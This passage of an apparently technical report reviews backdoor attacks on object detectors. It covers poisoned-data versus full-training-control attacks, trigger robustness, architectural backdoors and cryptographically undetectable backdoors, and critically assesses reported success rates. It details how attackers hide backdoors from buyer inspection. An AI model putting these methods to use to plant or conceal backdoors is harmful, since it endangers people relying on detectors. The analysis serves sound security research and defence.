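The T-shirt attack allows a cleaner comparison because the poisoned photographs stay the same while the attacker's control changes. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) added 552 T-shirt photographs to about 14,000 clean images. In the data-only version, they again left out the box around the person wearing the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. They then filmed volunteers in 17 short videos and counted the frames in which the detector missed the wearer. They excluded one video from the averages because the bear wasn't visible.

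| Detector | Control | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Data only | 97.9% |
| YOLOv4 | Data only | 98.6% |
| CenterNet | Data only | 99.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Data only | 14.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Data and training | 94.0% |

Two videos inflate the average success rate of the data-only attack on Faster R-CNN. Both were shot at the entrance to an underground car park and had success rates above 80%, while the other 14 averaged about 4%.

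Ma and colleagues trace the failure to the region proposal network, the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Because the wearer has no box, the network treats that part of the image as background. But it trains on only 256 sampled regions at a time and picks the background ones at random, so it often leaves out the wearer. This gives the detector few chances to learn to associate the shirt with background.

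An attacker who controls training can remove this element of chance. In the full-control version, Ma and colleagues annotated the wearer correctly but changed the sampling so that regions matching the wearer counted as background. They also added a loss term that makes the wearer's features resemble those of a blank patch. Clean accuracy was 79.8 mAP@0.5 for both the benign and the backdoored model.

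These results show that Faster R-CNN resists one kind of poisoning at a poisoning rate of about 3%, but not that two-stage detectors resist poisoned data in general. In the COCO tests above, the annotation-deleting version of Luo and colleagues' attack hid 40% of objects from the same detector at a poisoning rate of 25%. A malicious trainer can thus use fewer poisoned images, while an outsider might make up some of the difference by poisoning many more, if nobody notices them.

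The near-perfect results on the other three detectors seem to conflict with the BadDet+ paper, in which disappearance attacks using only poisoned data did poorly on FCOS, also a one-stage detector. But the tasks were very different. Ma and colleagues hid only people, and their trigger was a shirt that covers much of the body. Dunnett and colleagues tried to hide objects of any class with a square no wider than a tenth of the object's shorter side. Poisoned data may be sufficient when the trigger is large and distinctive and the attack targets a single class, but neither paper tests this directly. The T-shirt figures also come from consecutive video frames of a few scenes, so the roughly 11,000 frames amount to far fewer independent tests.

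### Does the backdoor last longer?

A buyer may train the detector further, so a malicious trainer would want the backdoor to survive that training. The evidence doesn't show that control of the original training does much to help it survive.

Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set, and repeated each test ten times with different images. They used ordinary fine-tuning and a variant designed to find more stable solutions. Before fine-tuning, BadDet+ hid over 90% of the triggered signs with fixed trigger placements. Afterward, it still hid more than 40% in most cases. For misclassification, BadDet generally survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS. A buyer with more clean data might weaken the attacks further, since 100 images is very few.

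A backdoor planted by poisoned data alone also survived longer retraining in the T-shirt experiments. Ma and colleagues retrained their backdoored CenterNet to detect two new classes, elephants and stop signs, using 100 passes through a mix of VOC and COCO images. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%.

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues knew of no method for removing or blocking backdoors that was designed for detectors and worked across architectures. They tried compressing images as JPEGs before detection, but this substantially weakened BadDet+ only at settings that also reduced clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues have since proposed ODPure, a defence designed for detectors.

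### Choosing the output after delivery

AnywhereDoor lets the attacker choose what the trigger does each time they use it, whereas all the attacks above fix this before training. Lu and colleagues train a second network, the trigger generator, which takes an instruction such as "hide the buses" and produces a faint pattern that encodes it. The attacker tiles this pattern over the entire image, so they must be able to alter the digital image before it reaches the detector. A sticker on an object wouldn't work.

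Giving every possible instruction its own trigger would leave the detector with too many triggers to learn. Lu and colleagues count 384 instructions for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. (The number should be 403, because 20 classes allow 380 ways of relabelling one class as another, not the 361 they count.) They instead build each instruction from two parts, the classes to remove and the classes to add. Relabelling people as cars, for example, means removing people and adding cars. The detector then has to learn only 21 removal patterns, 21 addition patterns and how they combine.

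On Faster R-CNN and PASCAL VOC, one backdoored model achieved all of the following, while its clean mAP fell from 55.9 to 53.1:

| Instruction | ASR |
|---|---|
| Hide every object | 97.5% |
| Hide one chosen class | 86.2% |
| Relabel every object | 97.8% |
| Relabel one chosen class as another | 80.6% |
| Add false objects | 88.8% |

On COCO, which has 80 classes, hiding or relabelling a chosen class worked only 54–58% of the time on the same detector. YOLOv3 was harder to control, and relabelling a chosen class on COCO worked 31% of the time on it.

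The figures for relabelling a chosen class deserve some caution. The main text refers to hundreds of possible class combinations, but according to the appendix, the researchers used only 5 classes for this attack, which allows 20 combinations. They also counted an attack as successful whether or not the detector still reported the true class, so some successes may be duplicate detections like BadDet's. For adding objects, they counted a single extra box anywhere in the image as success.

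Control of training alone didn't produce this flexibility. Marksman, an earlier attack on classifiers that also assumes full control, reached only 32.5% on the same relabelling task when Lu and colleagues adapted it to detectors. A version of BadNets with a separate trigger for each instruction reached 9.7%.

It is less clear how much AnywhereDoor depends on running the victim's training. Unlike BadDet+, it uses the standard detection loss, but it needs the training loop described earlier, in which the generator and the detector are trained together. The attacker also chooses the images for each batch so that common classes get enough training and unrelated objects don't undo the backdoor. Without this selection, instructions aimed at a single class failed.

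Lu and colleagues trained a generator together with one detector, froze the generator, and used it to backdoor a different detector. Success rates mostly held up, with some clear drops for the instructions aimed at a single class and for combinations with YOLOv3. An outsider could therefore train the generator with their own detector, without controlling the victim's training.

But the second detector still needed training on the generator's triggers, and AnywhereDoor poisons half of every batch. An attacker who controls only the data would have to put the triggers and altered annotations into a fixed dataset and get the victim to use it. Lu and colleagues don't test this, so it remains open whether such an attacker could have the same choice of outputs. Their claim that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the victim model is fair for the generator, but the victim model must still be trained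 on poisoned images.

### No inspection of the dataset

Full control of training gives an attacker a reliable backdoor on detectors that resist poisoned data, and AnywhereDoor shows that it can also let the attacker choose the output after training. The attacker also no longer has to hide the poisoned data from anyone, an advantage that success rates don't measure.

Data-only attackers limit what they change so that they pass the checks they expect. Cheng and colleagues' attacker leaves every annotation unchanged, in case somebody compares the annotations with the images. The attacker in *CIS-BA* (2025) works for a customer who outsources only the annotation and audits the data, so this attacker changes labels and leaves the images alone.

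A malicious trainer can put the attack in the training code instead of the data, so a customer who demanded to see the data might find little. In the full-control version of the T-shirt attack, the annotation file gives the wearer a correct box, and only the training code contains the instruction to treat that person as background. The customer would see some photographs of people in matching shirts, all properly annotated.

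## Why the backdoored model has the same structure as a benign one

A customer who buys a detector normally gets a file of weights and a definition of the layers, but not the training code. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the architecture, so the backdoored model is, in their words, "indistinguishable from a benign one in terms of structure". This is correct only as a claim about structure.

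### Training changes numbers, not layers

Somebody has to fix the architecture before training starts. That settles how many parameters the model has and which layer each one belongs to. A training step then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \rho\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\rho$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ has one entry per parameter, so the new list of weights is as long as the old one. Poisoned images, false annotations and extra loss terms like the one in BadDet+ change the values of the gradient's entries, but not their number. The finished model needs only its layers and weights to run, so it doesn't include the loss. AnywhereDoor's trigger generator is a separate network that the attacker keeps.

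The attacker can work within a fixed architecture because a false list of objects, like a true one, consists of boxes, classes and scores. A given architecture might still have no set of weights that handles both clean and triggered images as the attacker wants, or training might fail to find one. The evidence that suitable weights exist comes from experiments, in which the attacks described so far worked to varying degrees on standard detectors.

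YOLOv3's output layer shows how little the attacker needs. On COCO, with 3 boxes per cell and 85 numbers per box, it has

$$3 \times (4 + 1 + 80) = 255$$

output channels, meaning 255 numbers per cell. If the layer before has 1,024 channels, the output layer has 1,024 × 255 weights and 255 offsets, or 261,375 parameters. A backdoor changes neither figure.

Take one of the three boxes in a cell at the centre of a person. With made-up scores, its 85 numbers might look like this:

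| Output | No trigger | Trigger hides the person | Trigger turns the person into a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 coordinates | Fit the person | Any values | Fit the person |
| Presence of an object | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| "Person" score | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| "Car" score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 78 other class scores | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The detector multiplies the presence score by the class score to get its confidence, which is 0.92 for "person" without the trigger and 0.02 when the trigger hides the person. To generate a false object, the detector would raise the same scores in a cell that shows empty road. Even SPONGE, which produces many false boxes, needs no extra capacity, because YOLOv3 already computes 10,647 candidate boxes for every image of 416 by 416 pixels, using three grids with 13, 26 and 52 cells per side. The attack only has to give more of those boxes high scores.

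To make the detector report a class that isn't on its list, an attacker would have to widen the output layer. An 81st class would need 3 × (5 + 81) = 258 channels, and a customer who ordered 80 classes could notice. The usual attacks avoid this by choosing a class the detector already has, or "background", as the target.

A matching structure on delivery doesn't even mean that the trainer used this structure throughout. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, added a layer to image classifiers just before the output layer, trained the models, and planted the backdoor by altering the extra layer's weights. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so they could then merge them:

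$$W_{\text{out}}\,(W_{\text{bd}}\,z + b_{\text{bd}}) + b_{\text{out}} = (W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{bd}})\,z + (W_{\text{out}}\, b_{\text{bd}} + b_{\text{out}})$$

The extra layer followed by the output layer is equivalent to a single output layer with new weights. The delivered classifier therefore keeps its original architecture and differs from its clean counterpart only in that layer.

### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

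"Indistinguishable" could mean that the two models have the same structure, that they are about equally accurate on clean images, or that they have the same weights and internal workings. The argument above shows only that they have the same structure.

Having the same structure as a benign model doesn't show that a backdoored model is as accurate, because a YOLOv3 with random weights has the same structure as a good one. The attacker has to aim for normal accuracy and then measure it, and doesn't always achieve it. BadDet+ lowered DINO's clean mAP by about six points, while the T-shirt backdoor didn't measurably reduce Faster R-CNN's accuracy.

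Researchers can report such differences because they also train a benign version of the model. A buyer usually doesn't have one, since a buyer able to train it would hardly need the supplier. If the supplier trained a well-known detector on COCO, the buyer can compare its score with published benchmarks instead, but there may be nothing to compare with for a detector trained on a company's own images. If such a detector reaches an mAP of 52, the buyer can't tell whether training without a backdoor would have reached 52 or 58.

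A backdoored model must have different weights from every benign model with the same architecture, because identical weights would give the same output for every image (apart from rounding errors), including images with triggers. But benign models trained from different random starting weights also end up with different weights, so an inspector needs to find a difference caused by the backdoor rather than by ordinary variation.

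Wang and colleagues say the backdoored model has the same structure as a benign one, but their defence relies on the two differing in other ways. Their scanner looks for a difference in the detector's class predictions before non-maximum suppression. They found that these predictions shift even on clean images.

### What a layer listing or a checksum can show

Buyers can check structure cheaply in several ways, but each check covers less than it may seem to.

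| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Layer listing | Extra, missing or resized layers | The weights' values, and often how the layers connect |
| Parameter count | Added or resized layers that have parameters | The weights' values, and added operations without parameters |
| File size | Large additions to the file | The weights' values, and small additions |
| Checksum | Whether the file is identical to a known file | Whether the known file has a backdoor |

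File size is the weakest of these. At 4 bytes per number, the output layer in the YOLOv3 example takes up about 1.05 megabytes with or without a backdoor. A supplier may have innocent reasons for saving the weights in a 2-byte format, which halves that size. A file may also contain notes or data left over from training, such as the optimiser's state.

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. It lets a buyer detect whether somebody swapped the file after a trusted publisher released it. If the publisher is the attacker, the published checksum was computed from the backdoored file, so the check succeeds. A checksum that differs from a benign model's isn't evidence of a backdoor, since two benign training runs would also produce different files.

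Loading the supplier's weights into the buyer's own copy of the architecture is more useful than any of these checks. Loading normally fails if a layer has the wrong shape, and the supplier's layer definitions never run. The buyer then knows the structure for certain, but still doesn't know what the weights do.

### Backdoors in the architecture itself

An attacker who is allowed to change the architecture can plant a backdoor that survives even when the user discards all the weights and retrains the model from scratch, which a backdoor stored only in the weights cannot do. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in image classifiers.

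The attack replaces an ordinary pooling layer, which shrinks the internal feature maps, with a malicious version connected directly to the input image. If the image contains a small checkerboard, the malicious layer adds very large values to the normal result, which ruin everything computed afterwards. Otherwise it adds roughly zero, and the network works as usual. The part that recognises the checkerboard consists of fixed operations with no learned parameters, so retraining can't change it and it doesn't alter the parameter count.

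Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained a VGG-11 classifier with a backdoor in its architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It scored 80.2% on clean images, compared with 81.4% for a normal model. On images with the trigger it scored 10.0%, which is what guessing would give. They then reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed backdoors planted through poisoned data or hand-edited weights, but the architectural backdoor still worked. In the example they show, the trigger made the model identify every face as Will Smith.

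This persistence limits the attacker's control over the output. The attacker doesn't know what the new weights will be, and the malicious layer treats all classes alike, so the attacker can cause errors but can't choose which ones. A similar backdoor in a detector would presumably ruin detections across the whole image instead of hiding one pedestrian, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested only classifiers.

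The backdoor is also visible in the graph of the network's operations and their connections. It needs a path from the input image towards the output that has no learned parameters, because training could otherwise remove the backdoor's effect. An inspector can reject any architecture with such a path. In YOLOv3, for example, the shortcuts join feature maps inside the network, so a connection from the raw image to the detection layers would look unusual.

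Reviewers can miss an architectural change if they inspect the wrong graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys several ways to add malicious operations, including a tampered compiler or export tool that inserts them when it converts the model for deployment. The converted model then contains an extra branch that doesn't appear in the source code. The survey also cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted subgraph.

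Such models may also exist outside the laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on the sharing platform Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 findings. They later describe these as unsafe or suspicious findings in general, including architectural backdoors, although their introduction suggests that all of them concern architectural backdoors. They also say that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches, so they don't count the branches as confirmed attacks.

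The argument about structure still holds because it assumes that the attacker leaves the architecture alone, but that assumption is worth checking. Backdoors in weights and in architectures call for opposite precautions. Running the supplier's weights in an independent copy of the architecture removes an architectural backdoor but keeps one in the weights. A user who instead retrains the supplier's architecture on clean data removes the backdoor in the weights but keeps the architectural one.

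### Which benign model to compare with

A customer who specifies the architecture, such as a YOLOv3 for 80 classes, can compare every layer and connection of the delivered model with a public definition. Small deviations don't prove an attack, though. Bober-Irizar and colleagues mention that several slightly different definitions of standard networks such as ResNet are in circulation, and believe the differences are currently harmless.

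If the provider chooses the architecture, "the same structure as a benign model" may mean very little, because a provider with a private design can truthfully say that all its models share one structure. With an architectural backdoor, even honest training would produce a backdoored model, so no benign model of that architecture exists. The buyer has to ask what each component is for, which is much harder than comparing two lists of components.

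Adapting a large pretrained model raises the same question. The user of an open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO types in the names of the objects to look for, and the model compares regions of the image with that text instead of using a fixed list of classes. To adapt such a detector to a special task, a developer can keep its weights fixed and train only a few additional input vectors, called prompts.

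Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, hid a backdoor in these prompts. In their scenario, a user with a few hundred annotated images hires somebody to adapt the detector. Their attack, TrAP, adds learned vectors to the image and text sides, and a small network that adjusts the text vectors to each image. The attacker trains these parts together with the trigger. The additions have about 0.2 million parameters, compared with 21 or 36 million for the two versions of ordinary fine-tuning that Raj and Arora tried.

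The backdoored model has the same structure as a detector that an honest contractor adapted with prompts of the same kind. This is the appropriate comparison because the customer asked for prompts. The structure differs from that of the original Grounding DINO because the prompts are new. A checksum of the large pretrained part would be misleading, since that part is unchanged and would match the official release. The backdoor is in the small added part, which has no official release to compare against.

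Clean accuracy wouldn't raise suspicion either. On clean images from a dataset of vehicles, the original detector scored an mAP of 61.5 and the backdoored one scored 64.9, so the customer sees an improvement. The backdoored detector also labelled 79% of triggered objects as buses. Raj and Arora trained benign prompts on the same dataset, and those on the text side alone reached 66.8, but a customer wouldn't have that figure for comparison.

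Across six datasets, between 75% and 100% of triggered objects received the attacker's class. For disappearance attacks, nearly every method had a 100% success rate, including one whose triggers made no difference to the detector's average precision on vehicles. Raj and Arora acknowledge that the rate can be high because a model suppresses the class even without a trigger. They therefore also require the average precision for the class to fall by at least half when triggers are present, and TrAP met this requirement on five of the six datasets.

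The attacker's class has to be among the names the user types in, a restriction that a detector with a fixed list doesn't impose. The wording can also matter. When Raj and Arora changed "bus" to "a bus", the success rate dropped from 79% to 4%, but with "buses" it was still 71%. They suspect that the backdoor had overfitted to the exact word, so rewording may not help against other attacks.

### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

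Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that certain simple models can be given backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even if the buyer has access to all the weights. The proof relies on some widely believed assumptions in cryptography.

They compare an honest training procedure, Train, with a malicious one, Backdoor, which also returns a secret key. Whoever has the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives nearly the same verdicts on models from both procedures:

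$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(\text{Backdoor}) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(\text{Train}) = 1\big]\Big| \approx 0$$

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The definition uses probabilities because training is random, so each procedure can produce many different models. Like defences, the definition has black-box and white-box versions, and in the white-box version the test gets the complete description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the full description can also run every black-box check.

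Having the same structure is necessary but far from sufficient for white-box undetectability. It is necessary because, if Backdoor always added a layer, a test could tell the models apart by counting layers.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The attacker adds a component that checks part of the input for a valid digital signature and controls the output if it finds one. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature, so a tester won't find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

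Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this component from someone who can inspect the model's internals, and Eggen and colleagues consider it easy to find that way. The component also adds to the architecture, so Wang and colleagues' attacker couldn't use the construction without changing it.

The white-box proofs leave the architecture unchanged, but they apply to networks with a single hidden layer. One proof covers Random Fourier Features, a method that sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but contains a periodic pattern along a secret direction. Detecting the pattern would mean solving lattice problems that underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A similar proof for networks with ReLU units, a common kind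 of artificial neuron, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a sparse signal in noisy data.

This attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers in the starting weights, so the customer could dictate the data, the loss, the hyperparameters and the architecture and still receive a backdoored model. Besides verifying every step of the training, the customer would have to verify where those random numbers came from.

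The white-box theorems don't cover the detectors in this report, which learn their features through many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a pattern planted in the starting weights can survive such training. They also doubt that backdoors from poisoned data would meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences can detect statistical traces of poisoning. So their work doesn't show that attacks like BadDet are undetectable.

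The secret key may also give an attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

#### Extensions to deeper networks

Proving the same for a modern classifier again runs into the problem of the missing benign twin. Goldwasser and colleagues know exactly which distribution an honest first layer comes from, but nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training of a ResNet would produce. There is therefore no defined distribution from which the backdoored weights could be proved indistinguishable.

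In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) get around this by creating their own reference model. They add random noise to some of the weights of a pretrained image classifier and argue that the noisy version still gives the same answers, so it counts as clean. They prove that telling the backdoored model from this noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

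Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison should be with the original model, not with a noisy version that wouldn't arise naturally. This limitation is serious in practice because an honest supplier has little reason to add noise to finished weights. An inspector who detected the noise would have grounds for suspicion, even without proof of a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues' own attack on ResNet and Vision Transformer classifiers stays closer to ordinary trained models, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

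Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks. The weights with and without the backdoor follow almost the same distribution, so a tester could barely tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a random first layer that stays frozen during training and later layers that never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. Their backdoor also serves a different purpose, letting the attacker find two very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output.

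*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider class of networks by scrambling them with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical and note that the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits too. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature method to image classification, but hides the backdoor only from black-box tests.

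Cryptography is less useful for a backdoor that enters only through poisoned labels. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor can't be both easy to install and impossible to reconstruct. If training can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on language models, a trigger rule that was too hard for the defender to learn was also too hard for the attacker to install.

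This holds even if the attacker runs the training, but not if they write the rule into the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does. It is also of limited use to a buyer, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggered or not, and the proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not about detecting that a model has a backdoor.

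None of these works covers object detectors, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published an extension to detectors. Some parts might carry over. For example, Choudhary and colleagues alter fully connected layers, which the standard Faster R-CNN has in its second stage. The signature method would probably be of little use to an attacker who wants to fool a camera with a sticker, because a digital signature has to be correct to the last bit, and distance, lighting and image compression all change the pixels that reach the detector.

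## What the attacker needs after the model is delivered

An attacker who trains the model loses control of it once the customer has it. After that, the backdoor works only if the trigger reaches the detector's input and the backdoor has survived any changes the customer made to the model. The attacker can prepare for both conditions during training but can't guarantee either.

A published attack success rate of 98% means that the attack worked in 98% of the test cases. In nearly all of those tests, the researchers put the trigger in view themselves and left the model's weights unchanged, so the rate usually doesn't measure whether an attacker could get the trigger into view or whether the backdoor would survive changes to the weights.

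### Editing the image or placing an object

The attacker can edit the digital image after the camera has taken it, or put a real object in front of the camera. The detector then computes one of two things:

$$f_\theta\big(T(x)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f_\theta\big(C(s \oplus o)\big)$$

As before, $T$ adds the trigger to a finished image $x$. In the second expression, $s$ is the scene, $o$ is the object the attacker adds to it, and $C$ stands for everything between the scene and the detector, including distance, angle, lighting, the lens, compression and resizing. The attacker chooses $T$ exactly, to the pixel, but has little control over $C$.

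To edit images from somebody else's camera, the attacker has to break into the camera, the connection or the computer that runs the detector. *CIS-BA* calls digital triggers impractical against real-time systems for this reason. An intruder with that much access may not need a backdoor, since they could erase a pedestrian from the frame or replay an old frame. Editing makes more sense where the attacker supplies the images, for instance by uploading them to a website that screens them with a detector.

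Using a physical object as the trigger requires no access to the computer, but somebody has to put the object in front of the camera by wearing the shirt, sticking the sticker on the sign or leaving the mug on the table. Sometimes the victims bring the trigger themselves. Ma and colleagues imagine an attack on a company's staff in which the trigger is the company uniform, so the attacker would never have to go near the workplace.

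The literature's labels "digital" and "physical" often describe how researchers made their test images rather than what an attacker could do. Anybody could print the chessboard pattern from BadDet, for example. BadDet states that its attacks "can also generalize to the physical world", but it tested only edited images, so it gives no evidence for this. AnywhereDoor's faint pattern does have to be added by editing the image. Liu and colleagues point out that cameras have trouble capturing very faint triggers, so making a trigger harder for people to see also makes it less useful outdoors.

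### Clothing, signs and a basketball

*Dangerous Cloak*, the T-shirt study from 2022, was the first detailed test in front of a camera. Its training photographs showed people wearing the trigger, a shirt that cost about $3.50 online, and its test videos showed different people. The shirt nearly always hid its wearer from the three one-stage detectors.

Ma and colleagues compare their results with earlier adversarial patches and printed T-shirts, which hid people from YOLOv2 between 17% and 64% of the time. The test sets and detectors differ, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that a backdoor would do better, because it doesn't depend on a weakness the detector already has.

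In two clips filmed in a crowded canteen, where only the person in the trigger shirt knew about the experiment, all three one-stage detectors missed that person in every frame. The camera was within 4 metres and at most 10 degrees off to the side, which is close to the easiest case for the attacker.

The shirt works only while the camera can see the bear on it. In the video that Ma and colleagues left out of their averages, three people walk away from the camera, and the detectors found the wearer throughout. They seem to have left out similar frames from other videos. In one, the wearer turns a full circle. Ma and colleagues write that the detector finds him when the bear is out of sight, yet they report a 100% success rate for CenterNet. The averages therefore describe how well the shirt works when the bear is visible, and somebody crossing a monitored car park would be detected more often.

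The attack also depended on training photographs that resembled the place of use. With the original 502 photographs, the average success rate on YOLOv3 was 86%, and it fell as low as 58% on a crowded basketball court. Adding fifty photographs taken in worse light and from further away raised the average to 98%. Ma and colleagues apparently added them after seeing where the attack failed, and then tested on the same videos. The success rate would therefore probably be lower in a new location, especially one the attacker has never seen.

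In later tests, artificial triggers often lost much of their effect in the real world. Zhang and colleagues, who designed SPONGE and BLINDING, filmed several triggers and counted successful attacks over 100 frames. Triggers with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as the angle and distance changed. They then trained with many slightly different versions of the trigger, made by an image generator, and tested with a real basketball. The success rate stayed high at different angles and distances.

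*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this gap, testing several detector architectures on traffic signs and vehicles in real settings. Dunnett and colleagues summarise the result as poor generalisation from synthetic triggers, such as BadDet's, to physical ones. To address this, Doan and colleagues used Morph, which pastes objects into training scenes. Their test videos show detectors misclassifying give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Even BadDet+ lost a good part of its success on photographs from the same work.

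Attacks don't always succeed less often in physical tests than on benchmark data. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors for thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, and used temperature as the trigger. Their highest success rates were 98.2% on benchmark data and 98.4% with a real thermal camera at a road junction and in a car park. Because these are best results, they are weak evidence of the typical success rate in either setting.

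### A person under an umbrella

The trigger in *CIS-BA* (December 2025) is a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker finds the training images that show this and either deletes the person's annotation or relabels the person as a stop sign. COCO already contains 1,779 such images, 1.5% of its training set, so the attacker doesn't have to add or edit any images.

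The trigger is present when the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges both lie between the umbrella's. For example, a person whose box runs from 100 to 160 across and from 200 to 380 down meets these conditions if the umbrella's box runs from 80 to 180 across and from 170 to 230 down. If the umbrella tilts and its right edge moves to 155, the person's box extends 5 pixels past it, and the detector should report the person as usual.

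The researchers filmed nine videos with a phone. In six, the umbrella stayed properly overhead while the light, angle and distance varied, and average success rates on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 were between 98.8% and 99.7%. In the other three, people moved the umbrella around, and the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%. The detectors also misbehaved in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames in which the umbrella was in the wrong place, depending on the detector and the goal. The worst single result was 11%. In the video that produced it, the researchers found that both the failures and the false alarms came from frames close to the rule's boundaries.

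The paper concludes that the attacker may need more control over the scene, for example by using a larger umbrella or managing how people hold it. This somewhat weakens its claim that the attack requires a much less capable attacker. The claim holds for training, where the attacker only changes annotations, but the attacker needs more influence over the scene once the detector is in use.

A common trigger also activates the backdoor without the attacker's involvement. On a rainy day, the detector would miss anybody with an umbrella, and the user might notice long before the attacker needed the backdoor. If the trigger is as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in its training images, about 75 validation images contain it. This hardly affects the average score (mAP@0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points), but somebody who looked at the umbrella pictures would see the problem. *Phantom* (2026)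 also uses interactions between objects as triggers and reports success in physical environments.

These tests of shirts and umbrellas don't resemble driving very closely, so the results are better evidence about surveillance cameras than about cars. The shirt was tested at up to 10 metres and the umbrella at up to 17 metres, while a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second. The camera also stayed still in every T-shirt video except one, in which it moved around a standing person.

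### Moving the mug

DETOUR (April 2026) attempts to overcome the weakness described earlier, that a backdoor trained with its trigger in one corner rarely works elsewhere in the image. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several sides and pasted the photographs into COCO images at different positions and sizes during training. They compared this with a baseline whose trigger was always in the top-left corner. They tested both by moving a 50-by-50-pixel trigger across 640-by-640-pixel images in 50-pixel steps.

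| Goal | Baseline, top-left corner | Baseline, all positions | DETOUR, top-left corner | DETOUR, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel every object as one class | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Shift every object to another class | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Hide every object | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| Hide one class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Add false objects of one class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
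| Add false objects of random classes | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Average | 94.4% | 20.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% |

With the trigger in the corner, the two attacks work equally well. Averaged over the whole image, the baseline's success rate falls by more than three quarters, while DETOUR's falls by about 3 points. A buyer may therefore learn almost nothing about the danger in use from a success rate measured only at the training position.

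The trigger's size in the image also affects whether the attack works. In a separate test with a fixed 50-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 87% of the time at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and under 10% at 10 pixels. An object looks a fifth as wide from five times the distance, so a trigger that works on a nearby table might fail across the room. The user's settings can also shrink the trigger. If software reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416, an object 50 pixels wide ends up at about 11.

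Liu and colleagues call their attack practical and say that cameras can reliably activate it, but they didn't point a camera at a mug and run the detector on the result. They pasted photographs of mugs into the test images, which avoids shadows, glare, motion blur and a hand around the handle. These photographs seem to come from the same set as those used in training. They also define success generously for the misclassification goals, since according to the appendix an image counts as soon as one object in it gets the wrong class. The experiment is good evidence about position and size, but it doesn't show that the attack works in a real room.

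The studies differ in how the trigger got into the training and test images:

| Work | Trigger in the training images | Trigger in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Photographed on a person | Filmed |
| *CIS-BA* | Already in COCO's photographs | Filmed |
| Zhang and colleagues, final version | Varied versions from an image generator | Filmed (a real basketball) |
| Doan and colleagues | Pasted in | Filmed |
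| Chan and colleagues | Pasted in | Pasted in |
| Liu and colleagues | Photographs of a mug, pasted in | Photographs of a mug, pasted in |

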